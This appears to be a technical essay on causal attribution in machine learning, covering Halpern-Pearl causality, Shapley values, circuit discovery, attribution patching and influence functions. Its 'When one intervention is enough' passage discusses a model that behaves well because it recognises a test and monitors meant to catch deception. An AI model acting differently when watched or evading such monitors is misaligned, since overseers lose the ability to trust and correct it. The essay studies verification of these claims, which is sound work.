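Courts often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither passes the test. A reward model that gives full marks for either an apology or a legal citation creates the same problem. If an answer contains both, deleting either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

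Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful definition in 2001. It uses a causal model, which lists variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition. A set of events is now an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
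2. If the events had been different, and some choice of other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on it.

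In the forest example, holding other variables at their actual values never makes the fire depend on the lightning alone or the match alone. Changing both prevents the fire, so together they are the cause, and each is part of it. Two earlier versions of the definition also let us set other variables to values they did not have. If we suppose that nobody dropped the match, the fire depends on the lightning, and likewise for the match if there was no lightning, so these versions count each event as a cause by itself. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right.

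The answer also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we add a variable for whether the match started the fire without any lightning. Its actual value is "no", and if we hold it there, removing the lightning prevents the fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considers this reasonable, because adding the variable signals an interest in whether the lightning was responsible. Developers know a neural network's equations exactly, but they still have to decide whether the variables are words, single neurons or groups of neurons.

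Checking a cause can require a long search for the variables to hold fixed. With 30 candidates, there are about a billion sets to try. Testing one set is quick, and Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. If the proposed cause combines several events, the check must also rule out every smaller combination of them as a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that checking is harder still under the 2005 definition, because each imagined change has to pass a further test over many subsets of variables. Checking is easier in some restricted models. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) studies diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail, and proves that checking a cause in them takes polynomial time under Halpern's simplified definition. Under the two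 earlier definitions, it remains NP-complete.

Causes can also matter to different degrees. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so its responsibility is 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch to make a vote decisive, so each vote's responsibility is 1/6.

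### The Shapley value

Unlike these degrees of responsibility, Shapley values add up to a fixed total. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 alone and 25 together. Players 1 and 2 earn 18 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 21, and players 2 and 3 earn 23. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add when the players join one at a time, taken over all six possible orderings. Player 1 adds 7 in the four orderings where they join first or second and 2 in the two where they join last, which averages to 5.3. Players 2 and 3 get 8.3 and 11.3, and the three values add up to 25 before rounding.

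For n players, let v(S) be what a group S earns. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties:

- The values add up to what the whole group earns.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same value.
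- A player who never adds anything gets zero.
- If two games are added together, so are each player's values.

To explain a model's output, researchers treat the input features as players and let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The formula then divides the difference between the actual output and the average output among the features. Researchers often call these shares SHAP values. They also use the formula to divide credit among a network's internal components or its training examples.

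When either the lightning or the match alone would have started the fire, the but-for test counts neither as a cause. With a fire valued at 1 and no fire at 0, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. But it also gives each 1/2 when the fire needed both. Halpern's definition distinguishes these cases, because it counts each event as a cause by itself only when both are necessary.

### Ways to leave out a feature

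Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so v(S) depends on how researchers fill in the missing values. The baseline version uses fixed reference values. The marginal version draws them at random from the data, regardless of the known features, and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features.

Suppose two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For an input where both are 1, the two versions give:

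| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the first feature known | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second feature known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the first feature | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of the second feature | 0 | 1/4 |

The marginal version measures how the model's output changes when someone sets one of its inputs directly. Changing the second input has no effect, so that feature gets 0. The conditional version measures how much an observer learns about the output from a feature's value. Here, an observer can determine the output exactly from either feature.

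A second model that outputs the second feature would behave identically to the first on every input that can occur. Its conditional values would also be 1/4 and 1/4, but its marginal values would be 0 and 1/2. The marginal values differ between the models because computing them involves running the models on impossible inputs, where the two features differ. Marginal values therefore help show which features a model uses, but they depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

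Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the right ones to use. SHAP was defined in theory with conditional averages, which the software approximated with marginal ones. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the quantity it replaced, and later attempts to bring the software closer to the conditional version were a mistake.

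Do-Shapley values, also called causal Shapley values, describe what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, where other features might change in response. Neither of the earlier versions does this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a feature's contribution by comparing the average prediction when someone sets the feature with the prediction when its value is unknown. In the example, suppose the second feature causes the first. Setting the second to 1 then also sets the first to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. If the first causes the second, or something else causes both, the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. We cannot tell which of these is true from data in which the two features are always equal, so computing do-Shapley values requires causal knowledge from elsewhere.

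Causal structure can also reduce the computation needed. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) groups together sets of features whose settings must have the same effect. In a chain of 30 features where each affects the outcome only through the next, setting one makes all the earlier ones irrelevant, so only about 30 cases need evaluating instead of a billion. The method saves no computation when every feature affects the outcome directly.

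### Which versions are tractable

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that the difficulty depends on both the version and the model. (They call the marginal version "interventional", because it sets the model's inputs.)

| Model | Baseline and marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that predict a number | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, but NP-hard if a dataset defines their distribution |
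| Tree ensembles that predict a class | Intractable | Intractable |
| Neural networks | Intractable | Intractable |

Attributing an output to features is easy for a linear model because each feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are known: its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the model instead outputs "yes" when the sum is high enough, a feature matters only when it tips the sum over the threshold, and computing its contribution requires counting how often that happens. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that adding a threshold can alone take the problem from polynomial time to #P-complete. The problem becomes feasible again when each feature has only a few possible values and the model's weights have few digits.

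### Estimates with and without error bounds

Although exact computation is hard, averaging what the feature adds across random orderings of the features can give a good estimate with little computation. If the feature always adds between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above ε after m orderings to 2·e^(−mε²/2). About 2,950 orderings therefore give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. About 6,640 orderings are enough for this bound to hold for 100 features at once.

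An error of 0.05 may still be too large for ranking features. If 100 features share a total of 1, their average value is 0.01, but two estimates need to differ by more than 0.1 before we can tell which feature has the higher value. Reducing the error to 0.001 for all 100 features takes up to 17 million orderings, though fewer are enough if the contributions vary little.

The calculation also assumes that v(S) is known for every group that comes up. This is a mild assumption for the marginal version, because sampling one example from the data along with each ordering gives the same guarantee if the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. In the conditional version, v(S) is a conditional expectation, and Dagum and Luby's results imply that estimating one can be NP-hard even when a large error is allowed.

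Sampling bounds only the absolute error of an estimate, and bounding the relative error is intractable even for the marginal version. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites non-approximability results from a 2023 paper by Arenas and colleagues, and a simple example shows how such results can arise. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a 3-SAT formula is true and an extra switch is on, and 0 otherwise. The input being explained has the switch on, and coin tosses fill in missing features. Turning the switch on never lowers the average output, and raises it in at least one ordering if the formula can be true. The switch's Shapley value is therefore zero exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so an estimate with a bounded relative error would solve 3-SAT, as it would for probabilities in Bayesian networks.

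KernelSHAP, a popular method, evaluates a sample of groups and uses weighted least squares to find the value for each feature that best fits the results. Its estimates converge on the true values, and they have a small bias but much less variance than those of an unbiased variant. Marzouk and colleagues note that the method offers no formal guarantee. Without a known error bound, a single estimate is a proxy. Users can repeat the estimate to see how much it varies, but this doesn't reveal a bias that every run shares.

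A faster method multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline by the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. This fails for the forest fire. A network could compute the outcome as the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2, so a small change to either doesn't affect the output. The gradient method therefore gives both causes 0 instead of 1/2, much as the but-for test finds no cause.

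### Provable bounds for neural networks

Verified SHAP computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's baseline or marginal Shapley values. For one feature, it works as follows:

1. Put all groups of the other features into one collection, and bound what the feature adds to any of them. This involves passing ranges of values through the network's layers instead of single values.
2. Choose another feature, and divide the collection into groups that include it and groups that don't.
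3. Bound the contribution in each part, and average the bounds using the weights in Shapley's formula.
4. Keep dividing the parts whose bounds contribute most to the remaining gap.

Suppose a feature adds between 0 and 0.6 to the output, across all groups of other features it could join. Dividing the groups by whether they include a second feature gives bounds of 0.1 to 0.2 for those that do and 0.4 to 0.6 for the rest. Each part has half the weight, so the Shapley value is between 0.25 and 0.4. With further divisions the bounds always meet eventually, though this can take exponential time. Unlike someone waiting for a limit-computable quantity to converge, the user knows at every stage how far the current estimate could be from the true value.

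Boetius and colleagues tested the method on small networks with up to 60 features, using one graphics processor and a 600-second time limit. The table shows median times over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means that half the width of every interval is at most 10% of the model's output.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | One of 8 units | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
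| Default | 23 | Three of 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | Two of 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | Two of 8 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Two of 32 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | Two of 32 | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | Two of 32 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

A standard program that tries every group of features ran out of memory above 20 features. The number of units matters less than how complicated the network's behaviour is. On the mushroom data, the method's running time grew only in proportion to network size, up to 32,768 hidden units, but the method failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets, including one whose network had only two hidden layers of four units. For an image classifier, it found exact values for 64 patches of an image in 34 seconds, because the output was the same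 for many groups of patches.

With 60 features, a 10% margin can separate only the most important features from the rest. If the average prediction is near zero, the features' values add up to roughly the output, so the average value is less than 2% of the output. For one sonar input, the method narrowed the margin to 1.13% within 400 seconds.

Researchers can also use exact values to check the estimators. LeverageSHAP, a newer method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Another method, TreeMSR, was erratic on neural networks, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not shown. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and it is unknown whether the ranking holds for larger ones.

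### When exact values mislead

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature while being nonzero for an irrelevant one. They define relevance logically. Some sets of features guarantee the model's output when fixed at their current values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed from it.

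This can happen in a model with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 3 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it outputs 4 if the second is 1 and 0 otherwise. If both features are 1, the output is 3. Fixing the first feature at 1 guarantees this output, but fixing the second at 1 doesn't, so only the first is relevant.

The average output is 2.5. It rises to 3 if only the first feature is known, to 3.5 if only the second is known, and to 3 if both are. The first feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Halpern's definition agrees with the logical one here. Changing the first feature changes the output from 3 to 4, so it is a cause of the output being 3, while changing the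 second has no effect.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. The proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often trained models behave this way. The paper lists the distribution of such functions as a direction for research.

Marzouk and colleagues write that researchers introduced the alternatives to the conditional version mainly to fix its failings, which they cite Huang and Marques-Silva on. Switching versions doesn't help in this example, though it is one reply to the criticism. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions coincide. The baseline version, with both reference values at 0, gives 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second, which is the same wrong order. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and don't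 defend the axioms. They aim to provide exact values for a method that many people already use.

A better defence is that the Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3.5 when the first is unknown. But the objection is still decisive against treating a high Shapley value as evidence that this particular output depends on the feature. For that purpose, even an exact Shapley value is a proxy, and tighter bounds would not improve it. People could look directly for the smallest set of features that guarantees the output, but Bassan and colleagues note that this problem is also at least NP-hard for neural networks.

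## Finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour

Researchers can also ask which internal parts of a network, rather than which input features, produce an output. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that accounts for one behaviour. A component can be a single neuron, a filter in an image classifier, or an attention head, which moves information between words in a language model.

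The ideal is either the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off, or the smallest set of components whose removal stops the behaviour. Either property should hold over a range of inputs, because a circuit that matches the network on ten prompts may fail on others.

"Smallest" can mean several things, as a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 copy x₁, components 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ, and component 6 is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. Several sets of components reproduce it when the others are set to 0:

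- All six. Removing component 1 breaks the behaviour, but removing component 6 is harmless. A circuit with at least one component it cannot lose is called quasi-minimal.
- Components 1, 2 and 3. No single component can go, but 2 and 3 can go together.
- Components 2 and 4. No smaller part of this circuit works.
- Component 1 alone, which is the smallest circuit of all.

Components 2 and 4 do the same job as component 1 in a different way, so there can be more than one circuit with no unnecessary components. This also happens in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

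### Which searches are tractable

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies these searches in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Transformers contain such layers, so the results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in language models.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
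|---|---|---|
| Do some k neurons or fewer reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some k neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
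| Which circuit works and has one known neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

In coNP problems, "no" answers are quick to check instead of "yes" answers. Theorists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Its problems have the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree?", so even checking one proposed circuit may require a search through the inputs. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

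Approximation doesn't help with the first three questions either. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest the user chooses. Randomised algorithms and algorithms that are right on nearly all networks also fail. These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

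The last question in the table is tractable because binary search can answer it. If the components are removed one at a time in any fixed order, the output starts right and ends wrong, so at least one removal must break it. The search removes the first half of the components, then tries removing more if the output is still right and fewer if it is wrong, halving the range each time. For a million components this takes about 20 tests. The components left just before the breaking removal form a circuit that works and needs at least one of its components, but any number of the others may be useless.

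The answer also depends on how many inputs it must hold for. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example that removes parts of the input instead of parts of the model. A decision tree classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are necessary over all 4.3 billion combinations. Simas didn't need to run every combination, because each leaf of the tree gives the same prediction for a whole box of inputs. Neural networks seldom have such a simple structure.

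### Activation patching and greedy search

Activation patching measures what one component contributes to a behaviour. Suppose a language model completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the first prompt with one component's activation copied from the second, and subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". If this difference falls from 3 without the copied activation to 1 with it, the component's effect is −2.

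This number is exact for that component, that pair of prompts and that replacement. But each component needs a separate run on each prompt, so testing 10,000 components on 1,000 prompts takes ten million runs. Measuring components one at a time also doesn't show which ones work together.

To build a circuit, greedy search starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, removing each one if its removal changes the behaviour by less than some threshold. Because the method runs in polynomial time, Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. They think it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with the ideal ones.

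Hadad and colleagues give an example where greedy search removes nothing. Components A, B and C each output x, for x between 0 and 1, and the network computes A − B + C, which equals x. Removing A or C makes the output 0, and removing B makes it 2x, so no single removal is acceptable. Yet C alone gives the right output. They prove that greedy search cannot get stuck in this way if adding components never breaks a working circuit. In this example, adding A to C does break it, because the output becomes 2x.

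Similar doubts apply to published circuits. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can pass common formal tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from the literature. Those that researchers had hard-coded into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

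### Backup components

A network may contain a component that takes over when another fails. Suppose A outputs 1, B outputs 0 while A works and 1 otherwise, and the network outputs the larger of the two. Removing A doesn't change the network's output, because B takes over, and neither does removing B. Removing one component at a time therefore fails to reveal A's role, for much the same reason that the but-for test misses both causes of the forest fire.

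Greedy search can even return the wrong component. If it visits A first, it removes A without harm and then has to keep B. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but contains only B, which did nothing in the intact network. A researcher can expose A's role by removing A while holding B at its usual value of 0, in line with Halpern's definition of causation, but only if they already suspect B.

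Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking for backups on a given input is feasible if the set of suspected components is small, however large the rest of the network is. A set of 20 suspected components has about a million subsets.

### Estimating patching effects from gradients

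Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with one calculation by applying the gradient method for input features to internal components. A single backward pass through the network gives a gradient for every component, and researchers multiply each gradient by the change in that component's activation.

The estimate is a linear approximation, so it fails for saturated components, as in the forest fire example. For f = min(1, x) at x = 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of setting x to 0 is 0 × (−3) = 0. The real effect is −1. The estimate can also be too large. Raising x from 0.5 to 10 has an estimated effect of 9.5 and a real effect of 0.5.

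Syed and colleagues argued in 2023 that attribution patching finds circuits better than greedy search does. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues described two ways attribution patching fails. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) summarises these as activation-region mismatch and cancellation. Activation-region mismatch is the problem with min(1, x). Cancellation happens when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide the component.

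Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network, not to the component itself. Let δ be the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. The real effect is then

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The second term depends on everything between the component and the output. It is almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the component's own activation function, and a correction based on that curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the second term itself takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

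The second derivative of min(1, x) is also zero at x = 3, so the one-step correction still gives an effect of 0. Five steps give −0.6 and ten give −0.9, because some of those steps start below the cap.

The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how quickly the second derivatives change along the way. If L were known, the corrected value would be an approximation. But Zhang and Wang estimate L from three points, and the resulting bound held for only 82% of the cases they checked on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma-2-2B, so the corrected value is still a proxy. (The bound also requires smooth functions, and min(1, x) has a corner.)

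### How well the estimates agree with real patching

Agreement between the two methods varies greatly from model to model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them in models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Good agreement in one model is therefore poor evidence of good agreement in another, and even a correlation of 0.946 does not put a bound on the error in the estimates.

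The errors in attribution patching follow patterns that researchers can use to correct them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2. Many components' errors on a single prompt also have the same sign. Their method measures a sample of components exactly, by actually patching them, and adds the median error to all the unmeasured estimates. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, for example, it adds 0.2, so the outlier doesn't distort the correction. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

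With 256 real measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same running time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same kind. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

These comparisons all concern components patched one at a time. Zhang and colleagues note that accurate estimates of individual components' effects do not guarantee that a circuit is faithful, since its components act together.

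Other researchers change how the gradient is calculated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but uses different rules in the backward pass. This might fix a known weakness such as saturation, but it does not bound the error.

### What replaces a removed component

Researchers can remove a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. If a component outputs 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10, setting the component to zero changes the result by 10, but setting it to its average changes nothing. The first method tests whether the network relies on the component at all, while the second tests whether the component carries information about the particular input. A score for the component's importance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which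 replacement value was used.

Hadad and colleagues measured how much circuits depend on this choice in four small image networks. They found circuits by greedy search, replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros or averages. Then they checked whether each circuit still matched the network when those activations took any values that slightly altered images could produce. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Neither replacement was consistently better. Many of the circuits reproduced the behaviour only because of the specific values used as replacements.

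### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues also run a greedy search that removes a component only if a verification program proves that the smaller circuit stays close to the full network on every input in a region. The region contains all images that differ from one of three given images by at most a small amount in each pixel. For the classifiers, "close" means that the scores for the correct class differ by at most a fixed tolerance.

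| Dataset | Components | Ordinary circuits that meet the guarantee | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |

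Ordinary greedy search, which checks only the three images, took less than a second. The low pass rates in the third column are strong evidence that a match on a few examples doesn't guarantee a match on their close neighbours.

The guarantee is narrow. On MNIST, it covered changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel. With a limit of 0.05, the certified circuit grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons and took 1,700 seconds to find. The tolerance on the correct class's score was 2, enough to change that class's odds against another by a factor of 7.4. The other classes' scores are not limited, so the circuit could predict a different class. A stricter version certifies that the winning class keeps at least half its lead over the runner-up.

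Verification can also put a lower bound on the size of a working circuit, provided that adding components never breaks one. If removing some set of components from the full network breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must include at least one member of that set. A working circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest collection that includes a member of every such set. For 31 neurons, there are only 4,991 sets of up to three to check. Greedy search gives an upper bound, and in some runs the two bounds were equal, which proves that the greedy circuit was as small as possible.

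Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something different: that the choice of components is stable when the example set changes. With their usual settings for images, the method works as follows:

1. Delete each example with probability 0.6, and run any circuit search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and keep the components that are almost certainly chosen in more than 95% of such runs.
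3. Suppose someone now replaces one example. In 60% of runs that example is deleted anyway, so a component's share of runs can fall by at most 40 percentage points. It stays above 55%, which is still a majority.

If two examples change, the share could fall by 64 points, so these settings guarantee stability against only one changed example. Other settings guarantee it against up to 59 when the example sets are large. The method reuses calculations, so it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, and it runs on GPT-2 Small and large image classifiers.

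Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, however, because a search that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten components would receive a perfect certificate. The accuracy figures don't establish faithfulness either. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, but a circuit that reproduced the network would have made the network's mistakes. The test for each class also used only images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The results on GPT-2 are easier to interpret. On three tasks, the certified circuits matched the full model's perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than uncertified ones.

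### When one intervention is enough

Some safety claims need only one confirmed intervention. Suppose developers suspect that a model behaves well in a test partly because it recognises the test. They could take the component that seems to represent this recognition and replace its activation with the value from an ordinary prompt. If the model then misbehaves, the component influences its behaviour in that test, regardless of how the rest of the circuit works. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a backup component may have taken over. Gradient estimates are good enough for choosing which components to try, since each candidate is then tested by actual patching.

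One intervention can also refute a general claim. For example, the claim that a circuit contains everything the model needs for a dangerous ability is false if the circuit alone fails on a single prompt. Steering a model on a fixed list of prompts also requires only limited testing, because developers can check the effect on each one.

Claims about every input are much harder to establish. A monitor that watches a few components will catch every case of deception only if those components include at least one from each circuit sufficient to produce deception, including backup circuits. Likewise, a developer who deletes components to remove a dangerous ability has to show that the remaining components cannot restore it on any prompt.

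The main difficulty for both developers is proving that the claim holds on prompts nobody has tried. Finding the smallest such set is also hard, but neither developer needs it, because a larger set would do if deleting or monitoring it left the model useful. The developer who deletes components could even skip the circuit and examine the modified model directly, but would still need to prove the claim for untried prompts. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover only small changes to a few images, in networks with at most 72 components.

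## Tracing a behaviour to training data

A developer who finds a model giving harmful advice may want to know which training examples caused this. The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example and comparing the result with the original. If the original assigns a harmful answer a probability of 4% and a model trained without a certain forum post assigns it 1%, the post's effect is 3 percentage points.

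This quantity is computable, but it requires a separate training run for each example, so a model trained on a billion documents would need a billion more runs. Testing combinations of documents would take far more.

The ideal, retraining without the example, also gives different results from run to run, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Researchers usually compare averages over many runs, but the effect of one example can be much smaller than the variation between runs. If removing a document raises the average loss by 0.001, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, it would take about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". In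 a small regression problem, they found that removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, which a comparison of averages would miss.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Let J(θ) be the average loss over n examples, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. Giving an example z slightly less weight changes the training objective to J(θ) − ε·ℓ(z, θ), where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to 1/n removes z completely.

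1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) = ε·∇ℓ(z, θ).
2. If ε rises slightly from zero and the parameters move by Δθ, the left side changes by about H·Δθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. The right side changes by about ε·∇ℓ(z, θ*).
3. Therefore Δθ ≈ ε·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).
4. Setting ε to 1/n extrapolates to full removal. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query q gives

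change in the loss on q ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, training has reached an optimum, and H is invertible, so that the optimum moves smoothly as the weight changes.

The mean of ten numbers can be treated as a model with one parameter, θ, where the loss for each number x is (θ − x)²/2 and the Hessian is 1. A number 9 above the mean has a gradient of −9, so the influence function formula estimates that removing it changes the mean by −0.9. The exact change is −1, because the difference of 9 is spread over the nine remaining numbers. If five of the numbers are 9 above the mean and five are 9 below, removing the upper five changes the mean by −9, but the sum of their estimated effects is only −4.5. In general, the true change from removing k of n numbers is n/(n − k) times the estimate. The error is therefore about 1% when 1% of the data is removed,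 and a factor of two when half is removed. The formula still ranks the individual numbers correctly by how much removing each one would change the mean.

### Tests on neural networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the formula on small networks trained to classify flowers, comparing its estimates with the results of retraining from the already trained parameters. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, but 0.51 for one trained without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. These networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so errors from approximating it don't explain the poor results.

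On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that even the retraining results were noisy. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate how much such noise lowers a measured correlation. For a small image classifier, the variance between runs on the same data was 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of data. Even a perfect predictor of the average outcome would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single runs, or 0.77 with averages of five. The single-run limit is about 0.85 for their GPT-2 experiment and 0.92 for their experiment with BERT, another language model. A low correlation with retraining is therefore weak evidence against a method until someone has measured the noise.

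Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the formula and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, but the formula describes an optimum close to the current parameters.
- Researchers add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which has the same effect as penalising movement away from the current parameters.
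- Training usually stops before it reaches an optimum, so some of the change after retraining comes only from training for longer.
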